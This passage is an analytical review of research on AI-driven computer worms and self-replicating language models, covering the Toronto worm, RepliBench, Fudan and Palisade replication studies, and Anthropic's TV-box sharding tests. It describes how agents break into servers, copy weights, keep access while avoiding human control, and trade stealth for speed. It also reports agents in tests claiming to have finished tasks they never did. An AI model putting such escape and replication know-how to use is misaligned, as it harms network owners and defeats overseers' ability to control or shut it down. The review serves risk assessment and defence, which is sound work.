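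METR, a research non-profit that measures time horizons for software engineering, provides a closer match. AISI calculates from METR's results that the horizon for those tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own February figure for hacking was 4.7 months. Similar growth rates don't show that one ability causes the other, but together with the developers' statements, they suggest that hacking ability comes with the ability to carry out long software tasks and has less to do with breadth. That is a narrower premise than the one in the argument. A model that gained ten points by improving at chemistry and mathematics might be no better at breaking into a server.

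### Whether an AI worm needs general capability

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* presents evidence that the danger begins before models become generally capable, even if general capability does bring hacking ability with it. The University of Toronto team and its collaborators built a worm using an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, small enough to fit on one graphics processor, and it spread through most of a deliberately vulnerable test network. No open-weight model of that year scores above 146.5 in Epoch AI's table, and one that small would probably score lower. Even 146.5 is 16 points below the best score of June 2026, when the worm became public, a gap of more than a year's progress at the recent rate.

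The researchers explain this by separating the information a model has from its ability to reason about that information and choose an action. The information comes partly from the model's training text (knowledge) and partly from what it sees while working (context). They hypothesize that small models did badly in earlier hacking tests mainly because they lacked information. For instance, a small model might correctly identify the kind of flaw a website has, then fail because it can't produce the exact syntax the attack requires. A harness can supply the missing detail when the model needs it. The researchers think this also works as a cue, helping the model use knowledge it already had but would not otherwise have used.

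If they are right, the threat could arise before general capability improves, because knowledge about software flaws is mostly public and a harness can look it up. The best support for this comes from three targets with vulnerabilities that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. Given published information about them, the model gained full control in about three attempts out of five. For two of the targets, a single document was enough. However, the document the harness supplied contained exploit instructions, so the test is a better measure of whether the model could follow instructions than of whether it could work out the attack itself.

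The failures support the hypothesis less clearly. When the agent failed to exploit a flaw, it had usually found the right flaw and picked a suitable technique but written faulty code. The researchers interpret this as sound strategy and imprecise execution. This is partly convincing, because many of the errors were slips such as mismatched quotation marks. But they also count cases in which one step of an attack worked and the agent failed to carry the result into the next. Those cases look more like trouble following a plan, which extra information would not necessarily fix.

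A more basic objection is that much of the skill is in the harness. The researchers divided each attack into stages and wrote software that checked whether the model had completed one stage before letting it start the next. The harness also compared new plans with past failures and removed what had already failed. After several steps without progress, it made the model try a different idea. It also contained a library of attack guidance and ready-made tools for jobs the model did unreliably. So expert researchers had written a good part of the planning and recovery into ordinary software. They report that an agent with one general instruction and free use of its tools "fails rapidly".

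Wüest made the same complaint about PromptLock, whose instructions Wüest thought did too much of the model's work. The complaint is weaker here because the Toronto harness did not specify which flaw to look for on a given machine or how to combine the clues. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* also argues that the tools leave the model with the harder job of troubleshooting, since no tool works on every system. Researchers could test how much the model and the harness each contribute by running the same harness with weaker and stronger models, and the same model with parts of the harness removed. If a much weaker model did nearly as well, the worm would be closer to conventional malware with a very large set of methods.

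Whether the hacking skill is in the model or the harness makes little difference to a victim, because a worm carries its harness with it, but it matters more for forecasting. If a small model can make good enough decisions, an attacker still needs a good harness, which takes expertise to write but only has to be written once. General capability may then matter most before the worm is released. A strong hosted model might help write the harness, much as a coding assistant helped VoidLink's developer, and a much weaker model could make the decisions after release.

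## What a model must be able to do to copy itself

An intruder that has taken full control of a server still has to get a copy of itself running there. This was simple for WannaCry because the whole worm was so small. But a worm built on a language model has to transfer its harness and tens or hundreds of gigabytes of weights, install inference software, start the model and connect the harness to it. The second premise of the argument for a threat is that a generally capable model could do this on seized machines, using its own weights or those of a substitute model.

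### Four parts of the task

*RepliBench*, published in April 2025 by Black, Stickland and colleagues working for AISI, divides self-copying into four parts. An agent has to obtain money or computing power, get its weights out of wherever its developer keeps them, install itself on new machines, and keep its access there while avoiding human control for long periods. The researchers reached this list by starting from a successful escape and asking what it would require. They then broke each part into jobs small enough to test, which gave them 20 families of tasks and 86 tasks in all.

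AISI's *RepliBench*, a post that accompanied the paper, describes several of the tasks. In one, the agent opens an account with a cloud provider, including confirmation by email and text message. In another, it moves model weights to an outside server past security of varying strength. A third requires a false identity document and a matching selfie for a Know Your Customer check, which financial firms use to verify customers' identities. In a "recursive replication" task, the agent installs copies of itself across a network, and each copy has to do the same. AISI ran the tests in a closed environment and simulated outside services, such as payment companies, where it could.

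The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. These scores are pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, a 7% chance of success on each is enough to score above 50%, because 1 − 0.93^10 is about 0.52. Like Codex's hundred-attempt score, pass@10 overstates how well an agent would do on a monitored network.

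The models could rent cloud machines, handle cryptocurrency, write programs that spread by themselves and move weights past simple security. They failed the identity check, often because they drew crude ID cards with a basic image tool, and they struggled to set up copies that would keep running. Some failures may have had little to do with ability, because agents sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, refused after noticing that the environment was simulated, or left out steps that seemed ethically dubious.

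AISI claims only that a model that cannot do all the benchmark's tasks probably cannot replicate, and that a model that can do them all might still fail at the whole. Even the first claim depends on the kind of replicator. AISI's tasks suit a model that has left its developer and has to pay for its machines. Malware breaks into machines instead, so a failed identity check does not stop it. If the model is open-weight, its weights don't have to be taken from a company either. For an AI worm that runs on an open-weight model, breaking in largely replaces the first two parts, but the worm must still install itself and stay on the machine, which are the parts the models of 2025 were worst at.

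Models were improving quickly, though. In a later report on trends, AISI gave results for 11 of the 20 evaluations, which together covered all four parts. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They still did better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to them. AISI thought models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

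A model could also average 60% and never produce a copy if it succeeded 80% of the time at three of the four parts and never at the fourth.

### How separate scores combine

Copying fails if any necessary stage fails, so the chance of a complete copy is the product of the chances at each stage. With four stages,

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄

where each *p* is the chance of completing a stage once the earlier ones are complete. If each is 80%, the whole chain succeeds 41% of the time. If each is 95%, it succeeds 81% of the time. A gain of 15 points at every stage therefore roughly doubles the number of complete copies, and a model can go from failing more often than not to succeeding four times in five without a dramatic improvement at anything.

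The calculation is exact only if researchers measure each stage in sequence. Multiplying scores from separate tests, such as RepliBench's, assumes that success at one stage doesn't change the odds of success at the next. The result could therefore be too low or too high. A model that can finish three stages is probably better than average at the fourth, but small mistakes can accumulate over a long job, and the job may fill the model's working memory before the end.

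A second attempt at each stage makes an agent much more likely to complete them all. If the attempts are independent, an 80% chance of completing a stage rises to 96%, and the chance of completing four such stages is 85%. This is one reason the ability to recover from errors matters so much.

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) estimates a model's ability to replicate by combining its success rates at stages such as finding the agent's files, retrieving weights, copying files between machines and starting the copy. The estimate depends on how the rates are combined as well as on the rates themselves. A model that succeeds 80% of the time at each of four independent stages averages 80%, but has only about a 41% chance of completing all four.

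### Complete copies at Fudan

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai tested the whole process of self-copying. In their first study, from December 2024, a model from Meta made a working copy of itself in five of ten trials and one from Alibaba did so in nine of ten, according to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*.

In a larger study in March 2025, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues tested 32 systems, each with a different model but the same harness. They defined self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with the same functionality on a device the system can already access. A copy counted only if its model and harness were both running and responded to a greeting from the tester.

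Eleven of the 32 systems managed this at least once in ten trials. The best two each succeeded seven times, but with so few trials their true success rates could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 90%. The smallest successful model had about 14 billion weights, few enough to run on a good personal computer. The paper gives its success rate as 10% in one place and 30% in another.

The agent started in a container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. The researchers gave it valid credentials for a simulated cloud service, which supplied a second container with a suitable graphics processor. The agent then had to work out how its own software fitted together, transfer everything to the second container, and start it there. The researchers had deliberately left some required packages off the installation list, so the agent also had to find out which ones were missing.

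In further tests under harsher conditions, one of the models, Qwen2.5-72B, installed missing tools, shut down programs that were using the network ports it needed, and deleted existing files when the disk was too full. The paper reports that the model succeeded under these conditions but gives no success rate. This behaviour is relevant to malware because a seized server probably has more of these problems than a new container.

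Pan and colleagues presented their results as a challenge to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had tested their own models on separate replication tasks and seen little risk. They suspected that the companies' harnesses, which had not been described in enough detail to reproduce, had failed to show what the models could do. Their own harness made the model list what it had learned and what was still missing, then plan three steps ahead. They also found that more capable models succeeded more often. Success rate had a correlation of 0.69 with average score on LiveBench, a public benchmark, and no model with an average of 39 or lower copied itself. This supports the premise that generally capable models would be able to copy themselves, at least for models of that period and a fairly easy version of the task.

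*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the research, calls the evidence on replication conflicting. It rates replication as "weakly plausible" based on the Fudan result and "weakly implausible" based on RepliBench. The two studies conflict less than these ratings suggest. The Fudan team gave the agent a new machine and left the weights in a folder it could read. RepliBench's models mostly struggled with obstacles that this setup removed, such as identity checks and well-guarded weights, and with keeping copies running for long periods, which the Fudan trials did not require. The review's conclusion that neither study showed sustained replication through a realistic series of obstacles is better supported.

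### Breaking in and then copying

In May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, removed one of the Fudan study's allowances by making the agent break into the target first. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) put the agent in one container and a website with a single planted flaw in another. The flaws were of four kinds, all common in real websites: mistakes in how a site checks a password, fills in its page templates, builds database queries, and controls who may see restricted pages.

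The prompt gave the target's address and told the agent to break in, find login details and install a full copy of the model and harness. It did not name the flaw or explain how to use it. A run counted as successful when the model on the target answered a request.

The results below are from the first target and leave out runs in which the model refused the task.

| Model | Weights it copied | Took full control of the target | Produced a working copy |
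|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Its own | 9 of 25 (36%) | 0 of 25 (0%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 25 of 31 (81%) | 4 of 31 (13%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 30 of 47 (64%) | 9 of 47 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 28 of 48 (58%) | 16 of 48 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 36 of 36 (100%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 37 of 37 (100%) | 6 of 37 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B's | 35 of 36 (97%) | 29 of 36 (81%) |

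OpenAI's models showed a similar improvement. GPT-5 logged in to 45 of its 47 targets but never produced a working copy. GPT-5.4, released seven months later, produced a working copy in 12 of 36 runs (33%).

Claude's rise from 6% to 81% in nine months therefore came from getting better at installing software on an unfamiliar machine, not from better hacking. Opus 4 already broke in every time, but it copied the weights in only 8 of 36 runs. Opus 4.5 usually copied them and started the software, but ended up with a model that didn't answer. Opus 4.6 usually completed the remaining steps. Installing software this way is ordinary work for a system administrator, and developers have strong commercial reasons to teach models to do it.

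Qwen3.5-122B succeeded at least half the time at every stage, but the losses multiplied, and only 9 of its 47 runs produced a working copy. Of the 47 runs, 45 found the website, 34 obtained login details, 31 logged in and 30 took full control. Only 15 started the second agent that was supposed to do the copying, 12 found the model's files, and 9 copied the weights. Air and colleagues attribute most failures after the handover to agents running out of working memory or transfers timing out, "rather than capability limits". This distinction is hard to maintain for malware, because a worm that loses track of its task halfway has failed, although a better harness might well fix the problem.

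They also stress that Qwen3.6-27B, which is small enough for one graphics processor, matched GPT-5.4 at 33%. With so few runs, either model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to nearly 50%. The models also had different tasks. GPT-5.4 worked as a single agent and had to move the larger Qwen model, about 119 gigabytes, while Qwen3.6-27B moved its own smaller weights and passed the copying to a second agent.

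Leaving out refusals makes sense in a test of ability, but it greatly raises the success rates. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 requests, so it produced a working copy in only 7% of all runs. Counting refusals lowers GPT-5.4's success rate from 33% to 15%. The refusals depended on how the researchers worded the request. An attacker could keep rewording it, and could also train an open-weight model not to refuse.

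A worm's copies must also be able to copy themselves. Air and colleagues saved the state of a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B and had it attack a second target with a different flaw, then repeated this with a third. The success rate was 19% at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If each copy had only one try, all three steps would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. The researchers restarted from saved successes so they could study the later steps without waiting for an unbroken run.

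They then ran a continuous chain on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B broke into three machines in turn, each through a different flaw, and each new copy launched the next attack. This took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and nobody intervened. At 33% per step, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so one completed chain proves that such a chain is possible but is poor evidence of how often it would work.

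### Whose weights

The model with the highest figure in Palisade's study, 81%, copied another model rather than itself. Claude and GPT are hosted models, so the agents had no weight file of their own to copy. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B, which the researchers had placed on the starting machine, and a successful run ended with a working Qwen agent. In some runs, most often with Opus 4.6, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of using the supplied file.

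This is not self-replication by Pan and colleagues' definition, because the copy does not have the same functionality as the original. They excluded closed models from their tests for the related reason that the copy would still depend on the company's server.

A model can count as a replicator even though it needs hardware and software that others built, since nothing replicates without help. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that viruses rely on a host for their whole metabolism and that humans cannot make all of their own amino acids. But a virus does pass on its own genome. Because Opus 4.6 passed on Qwen's weights instead of its own, it is more accurate to call it an installer.

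Opus 4.6's 81% success rate applies only to copies that Opus makes directly. Those copies run on Qwen3.5-122B, which had a success rate between 6% and 19%, so from then on the system would spread at Qwen's rate. If Opus instead kept making every copy through the API, Anthropic could stop it by closing an account. A closed model would keep its high success rate from one generation to the next only if somebody had stolen its weights and the seized machines could run them.

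Hintze examined another route, in which a model trains its successor. In a test with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest pre-trained language models, a child model was trained on text generated by its parent. This took billions of tokens and days of computing, and the child acquired only part of the parent's knowledge. Hintze considers the method technically and economically infeasible for a large model at present. Downloading an existing model would be a much better way for a closed model to obtain a successor.

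It makes little difference to most victims which model is copied. The experts consulted for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more concerned about criminals using AI agents than about models acting alone, and a criminal using Opus has no reason to require that it copy itself rather than another model. The second premise allows a different model to be copied, so Palisade's results support it, but in a weaker form than the 81% suggests, because the copied model has to carry on the attack.

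A copy of a weight file is identical to the original, so natural selection has no variation to act on, and Hintze concludes that a model that reproduces this way cannot evolve. The prompts and harness could still change from copy to copy, like the text files of a personality self-replicator.

### Soft targets

Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, told The Guardian that the researchers' test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*). O'Reilly valued the research and accepted that it was probably the first demonstration of a model exploiting a flaw to copy itself to a new server, but said the result might look "far less scary" in a company with even a medium level of monitoring.

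Air and colleagues concede much of this. Their websites had no firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection. Each website also kept login details for the whole server in a place an intruder could find, which real websites rarely do. An attacker would normally need several more steps to get from a website to the server it runs on. They reply that the study was mainly about what happens after a break-in. The results for Claude support this, since its break-ins almost always worked while its success at copying varied.

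The defence applies to the findings about copying, but not to the overall success rates. Once Opus 4.6 had control of a target, it produced a working copy 83% of the time. If harder targets reduced its chance of getting in from 97% to 10%, its overall success rate would fall from 81% to about 8%, even though its ability to copy itself had not changed.

O'Reilly also objected that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network after every break-in would be as conspicuous as walking through a china store while swinging a ball and chain. Air and colleagues agree that large transfers, heavy use of graphics processors and new inference software are all detectable, but reply that the agents moved the weights in several different ways and that such transfers are routine in organisations that work with AI. This is a reasonable answer for the organisations most likely to own the hardware a copy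 needs, though even there, a familiar kind of transfer can look suspicious if it comes from an unfamiliar machine.

### When the number of copies would grow

A worm can fail on most of its targets and still spread if each copy tries enough of them. Let *p* be the chance that a copy succeeds on a suitable target, and *n* the number of suitable targets it tries before defenders remove it. Each copy then makes *p* × *n* new copies on average. The population grows only if this is more than one, so *n* must be greater than 1/*p*. Epidemiologists use the same condition for a disease, which spreads when each patient infects more than one other person on average.

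At Qwen3.6-27B's rate of 33%, a copy has to reach more than three suitable targets before it is removed to replace itself on average. At the 19% that Qwen3.5-122B achieved on its first target, it has to reach more than five, and at the rate for the third step, about 16. Even when the average is high enough, a single copy can fail on every target. If every copy tried exactly four targets at 33%, it would leave 1.33 new copies on average, but a worm that started from one copy would still have about a 43% chance of dying out.

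Time does not seem to be the main constraint. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Air and colleagues compare this with the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intrusion, which would leave time for 240 attempts at an hour each. The comparison is probably too favourable to the worm, because the median covers all kinds of intrusion, few of which involve moving 119 gigabytes.

The scarcity of suitable targets is a more serious limit. The 33% success rate applies to servers with an easy flaw, exposed login details, enough disk space and a powerful graphics processor. If only one server in a hundred met those conditions, a copy would have to try more than 300 servers on average to make one new copy, and each failed attempt could lead to its detection. Air and colleagues expect the search for such servers to be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. They did not test this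 search, since the agent always had the target's address, and they acknowledge that only a small fraction of servers on the public internet have suitable graphics processors.

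## Running on seized machines: small models, their limits and their critics

Two later studies tried to get around the scarcity of servers with powerful graphics processors. In the University of Toronto worm, a few well-equipped machines run the model for all the others. Researchers at Anthropic split a small model across cheap television boxes, none of which had enough memory to hold it alone.

### One model for many machines

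When the Toronto worm takes over a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it installs a copy of its model there. On weaker machines it installs only the agent's software, which sends requests to an infected machine that runs the model. The worm is therefore a weight-based replicator on some machines, while on the rest it works more like an API-based replicator with another infected machine as its provider.

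*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports 15 seven-day runs of a worm on an isolated virtual network, without human help. The network's 33 machines included Linux servers, Windows systems and "internet of things" devices, which are everyday devices with a network connection. On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them. Its copies made further copies, reaching about five generations in an average run and seven at most.

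The paper's summary says the worm exploited 73.8% of the network and replicated to 61.8% of it. The replication figure is right, since 20.4 is 61.8% of 33, but 23.1 machines are only 70.0% of 33. Dividing 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws the worm found gives 73.8%, so that figure seems to be the share of those flaws that led to control of a machine. The error is small and doesn't change the result.

Once the Toronto worm controlled a machine, it copied itself there about 88% of the time. In Palisade's experiment, Qwen3.6-27B did so in 16 of 28 cases (57%). Copying was easier for the Toronto worm on many machines because it sent weak devices some software but no model weights, so the two rates are little help in judging which model was better.

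Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week means doubling about every 38 hours. The early pace may have been faster, since a worm on a small network runs out of easy targets. Even so, WannaCry spread far faster. At the Toronto pace, an AI worm would spread very slowly across the whole internet but fast enough to matter within a single company. Air and colleagues give a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, by which time such a worm could have taken most of a network like this one.

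A real company might resist the worm better than the test network did. The researchers had planted common weaknesses across that network, and few companies are that exposed. They also gave the worm no means of covering its tracks and left out improvements that would have made it harder to detect. A security team would therefore probably notice this version early, though a criminal would have no reason to leave those improvements out.

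More generally, the paper argues that attackers have until now had to choose between cheap attacks and tailored ones. Expert intruders could adapt to a particular network, but their time was expensive, so they concentrated on valuable targets. Worms cost almost nothing per victim but worked only where their fixed methods applied. An AI worm can tailor each attack and runs on its victims' hardware, so each additional machine costs the attacker nothing.

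This is convincing on money, but it leaves out the work of writing the harness and the chance that each new attempt exposes the worm.

The researchers also say that defenders could not stop the worm by removing a single point of control, because several infected machines run the model, but this depends on the network. If an office has only two computers with a suitable graphics processor, disconnecting both would leave every other copy without a model to use. The design lets a worm spread where such processors are scarce, but defenders then have fewer machines to find.

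### A model on fifteen television boxes

A worm that could run on ordinary household devices would not have this weakness. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) suggests that small models may be months away from spreading across such devices. Zhou and Freeman work on the Anthropic team that tests for dangerous capabilities. In the kind of worm they describe, "the weights would become part of the malware payload", which is what malware delivers to a machine once it gets in.

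Each test covered a separate part of the process. In one, a small model had to get inference running on hardware it had not been prepared for. Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model with 9 billion weights, succeeded on eight of nine hardware types. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* gives examples ranging from a hobbyist's circuit board and Apple computers to specialised data-centre chips. This is good evidence of adaptability that earlier malware lacked, since a conventional worm needs a version prepared for each kind of chip.

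In another test, researchers checked whether cheap devices could run a useful model. They connected 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, which cost about $55 and had 4 gigabytes of memory each, and divided Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B among them, a technique called sharding. If each of its roughly 26 billion weights takes up half a byte, a common degree of compression, the model fills about 13 gigabytes. It ran across the 15 boxes at 0.39 tokens a second.

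The third test examined whether the agent could spread across eight rented cloud machines that imitated Android devices. The researchers had left an access port open on each machine, so the agent never had to break in. According to *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, they excluded hacking because earlier work had already shown that small models could do it. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 completed the sequence on all eight machines in four of five trials and on seven in the other, succeeding in 39 of 40 attempts.

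GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights and takes up more than a terabyte. It stayed on a separate server throughout and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each of the eight machines. It acted as an installer, like Claude Opus 4.6 in Palisade's study. Because the model that made the decisions never moved, the test came closer to demonstrating an API-based replicator than a worm that carries its own weights.

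### Models that can do the job and models that fit

| Model | Number of weights | Size at half a byte per weight | What it did in Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 744 billion | 372 GB | Directed the whole sequence from a separate server |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 13 GB | Ran across 15 TV boxes |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | Set up inference on 8 of 9 hardware types |

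GLM-5.2 could complete the sequence of steps but was far too large for the devices. Even at half a byte per weight, it would fill the memory of 93 of the TV boxes. The models that fitted could manage individual steps, but Zhou and Freeman report that models with 30 billion weights or fewer make mistakes when combining them. No other open-weight model in the tests finished the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. Tom's Hardware notes that the smaller models also did not make good use of an option to ask a larger model for help.

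This seems to conflict with Palisade's results. Qwen3.6-27B also has under 30 billion weights, and it broke into servers and copied itself in a third of its runs. Palisade Research's *Language models can autonomously hack* says the model needed only a single A100, a data-centre graphics processor. An A100 costs far more than a TV box and holds the whole model in its own memory. The two results are compatible if setting up a model is harder on an Android device than on an ordinary server, or if Palisade's harness gave the model more help. A small model can already copy itself between suitable servers, but nobody has shown that one can do so on cheap household hardware.

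A better harness might narrow the gap before better models do. The iXBT article describes a further experiment in which each copy of Qwen3.5-9B left its successors notes on what had worked and what had failed. With these notes, and no change to the model's weights, the share of successful attempts rose from 45% in the first generation to 84% in later ones. Qwen3.5-9B still could not complete the whole sequence.

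### Twenty-one minutes for a paragraph

Anthropic's TV boxes were extremely slow. A short plan followed by a command might take 500 tokens, and at 0.39 tokens a second that takes

500 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 1,280 seconds, or about 21 minutes.

A hosted model would usually produce the same text in seconds. From the number of tokens their agents needed, the researchers estimated that, at TV-box speed, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up inference on a new device, and Gemma4-26B-A4B would take 71 to 150 hours. For Gemma, this implies roughly 100,000 to 210,000 tokens of trial and error.

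Even these estimates may be favourable to the worm. The 15 boxes were on one local network, and sharding requires them to exchange data for every token. Boxes in different homes would exchange it more slowly. Many cheap boxes also have less than 4 gigabytes of memory.

Moving the weights takes much less time. A 13-gigabyte file is 104,000 megabits, so on a home connection that carries 20 megabits a second, the transfer takes

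104,000 ÷ 20 = 5,200 seconds, or about 87 minutes.

Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* reports cybersecurity experts' objections that models would be too big to move efficiently and could not find enough computing power to operate independently. For a model of Gemma's size, the objection about computing power is much the stronger of the two. Transferring the model adds only one or two per cent to the estimated set-up time, and the bigger problem with the transfer is that it is conspicuous.

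Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double within days. That is hard to reconcile with Gemma's set-up time if the model has to work out how to set up each device from scratch. A second working copy needs 15 more boxes, which would take 44 days at 71 hours each. The estimate seems to depend on a smaller model that needs fewer boxes, or on a worm that works out how to set up one box and then reuses the solution.

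Reusing the solution is plausible because many household devices are identical or nearly so. Tom's Hardware suggests a hybrid worm in which ordinary code handles routine work and a language model handles the unexpected. Such a worm would be faster than one that consults a model at every step, and it would need fewer machines that can run a model. It would also depend less on the model. A script that spreads across a million identical TV boxes is conventional malware, even if a model wrote it on the first box. The worm would need the model again when it reached a new kind of device.

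### What a captured fleet would be worth

Zhou and Freeman based their estimate of the computing power such a worm could collect on Kimwolf, a botnet that infected more than two million devices at its peak, most of them off-brand Android TV boxes. At 15 boxes per copy of Gemma, a botnet of that size could run about 133,000 copies, with the combined computing power of about 40 H100s, which are no longer Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. The researchers call the estimate rough because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026).

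Tom's Hardware found this unimpressive and calculated that setting up two million devices would take agents around 6,300 years of work, even at 28 hours each. But the copies would work at the same time, so the elapsed time would be much shorter. Going from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, or about four months at one doubling a week, provided that each copy makes more than one new copy on average before defenders remove it.

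A botnet's small amount of computing power is a good reason to doubt that it could train or run frontier models. It is a weaker reason to dismiss fears of ordinary damage, because a botnet can do a lot of harm without running any model. In 2016, the Mirai botnet, made up largely of devices such as routers and cameras, overwhelmed Dyn, a company that helped direct internet traffic. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, many people in the United States and parts of Europe could not reach Amazon, PayPal, Reddit and other sites.

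Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor and co-author of a 2017 study of Mirai that Anthropic cites, told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear but is less sure they will be what Anthropic describes. He points out that Mirai already ran on devices with different kinds of chip, although people had to adapt it to each new kind. AI could automate that work, but Bailey does not think Anthropic demonstrated this "in a compelling way", because the test network was emulated and getting into it was trivial. He expects such models to "change the economics between attackers and defenders" rather than do anything new.

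The Toronto researchers also emphasise economics, and Bailey's comment is compatible with their claim that AI worms would be a serious threat. An attack that used to be too expensive to aim at a small firm can endanger that firm even if the attack isn't new. His criticism of the demonstration is harder to answer. The eight-of-nine result shows a model coping with varied hardware, but the spreading test used eight similar machines with an open port, which required little adaptation.

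Bailey also calls the term "self-replicating" somewhat of a misnomer because of the sharding. Each computer infected in the WannaCry outbreak held a complete worm, whereas no single box in a sharded system holds the whole model, so only a group of boxes can reproduce. Sharding also makes the system fragile. If a household unplugs one of the 15 boxes, the group has to replace that box's share of the weights before the model can continue, unless another box already has a copy.

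Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, was harsher. Global News quotes him as saying that running a small model on cheap televisions is not a security crisis, and that the post had more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration". He is right that the TV-box test does not demonstrate a security crisis, but the post is fairly open about its limits. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes its line "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

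The charge of exaggeration applies better to an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet within six to 12 months, according to ETV Bharat's *Worries About An AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* (2026). The October experiments showed nothing close to that, and they did not test spreading through commercial data centres, which would have to supply the computing power for such a takeover.

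### Borrowing a better model

A worm can avoid the hardware problem by using someone else's model. TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says* describes Anthropic's version of an API-based replicator, which steals people's login details for commercial AI services and sends its requests there. The 50 kilobytes of text that define an OpenClaw agent would cross a 20-megabit connection in a fiftieth of a second, although the new machine would also need the agent framework. The replicator could then use one of the best available models at full speed, even from a device too weak to run a small one.

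But the provider can cut the worm off. This would be harder if the worm kept stealing new accounts, because each account's real owner would also be sending legitimate requests. The provider would still see all the requests in one place, so it would have a much better chance of recognising a pattern than any single victim.

A worm could also combine the two designs, using a hosted model while it had access and keeping a slow local model in reserve. Closing the accounts would then make the worm slower and less capable but would not remove it.

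A worm that runs without a provider has to use an open-weight model or stolen weights, so it matters how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI puts the lag in cyber ability at four to seven months. If hacking time horizons double every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, the best open-weight models can complete tasks about 36% to 55% as long as the best closed models can. A developer that keeps a dangerous model behind an API therefore gives defenders months to prepare. After that, an attacker may be able to download a similar model and run it with no provider to refuse the attacker's requests.

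The lag is longer for a worm that runs on household devices. AISI's figure describes the best open-weight models, which can be as large as GLM-5.2, and models small enough for cheap hardware take longer to reach the same level. The lag would be shorter for a worm that targets company servers with good graphics processors, because those servers can run larger models.

### The end-of-2026 forecast

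Zhou and Freeman write that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match the capability level of GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small weight-based replicators "may be possible soon after". TechRadar's summary goes a little further than the post and describes the worms themselves as becoming feasible by the end of the year.

The forecast extrapolates from Epoch AI's index of general capability, which is a questionable guide to whether a model can finish a long technical job. A 30-billion-weight model could match GLM-5.2's score and still fail to complete the sequence. A model of that size could also succeed earlier than the index suggests if developers concentrate on training small models to operate computers. The forecast does not cover speed. A model as capable as GLM-5.2 but the size of Gemma would still need 21 minutes to generate 500 tokens on the same 15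 boxes, although it might waste fewer tokens.

The forecast had not come true by late October 2026, with about two months of the forecast period left. Engadget still described small self-replicating models as a future development. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget that he would have guessed the summer of 2027, but that Anthropic probably has better information. Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois told AFP in mid-October that nobody had independently verified the experiments, though he found the results unsurprising.

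Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned against treating the scenario as a prediction. "It's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed", she said of its likelihood in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). A forecast about capability does not show how likely the scenario is, because somebody or something would still have to release the worm.

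### Finding and removing it

The fourth premise of the argument for a threat is that defenders could not remove the system quickly. As O'Reilly pointed out in objecting to Palisade's study, large transfers of weights are conspicuous, and devices that share a model also exchange data continuously while it runs. TechRadar reports Anthropic's view that this forces a trade-off between stealth and speed. If a worm spaces its transfers over weeks, they may look like ordinary traffic, but it will make fewer copies before someone cleans the machine.

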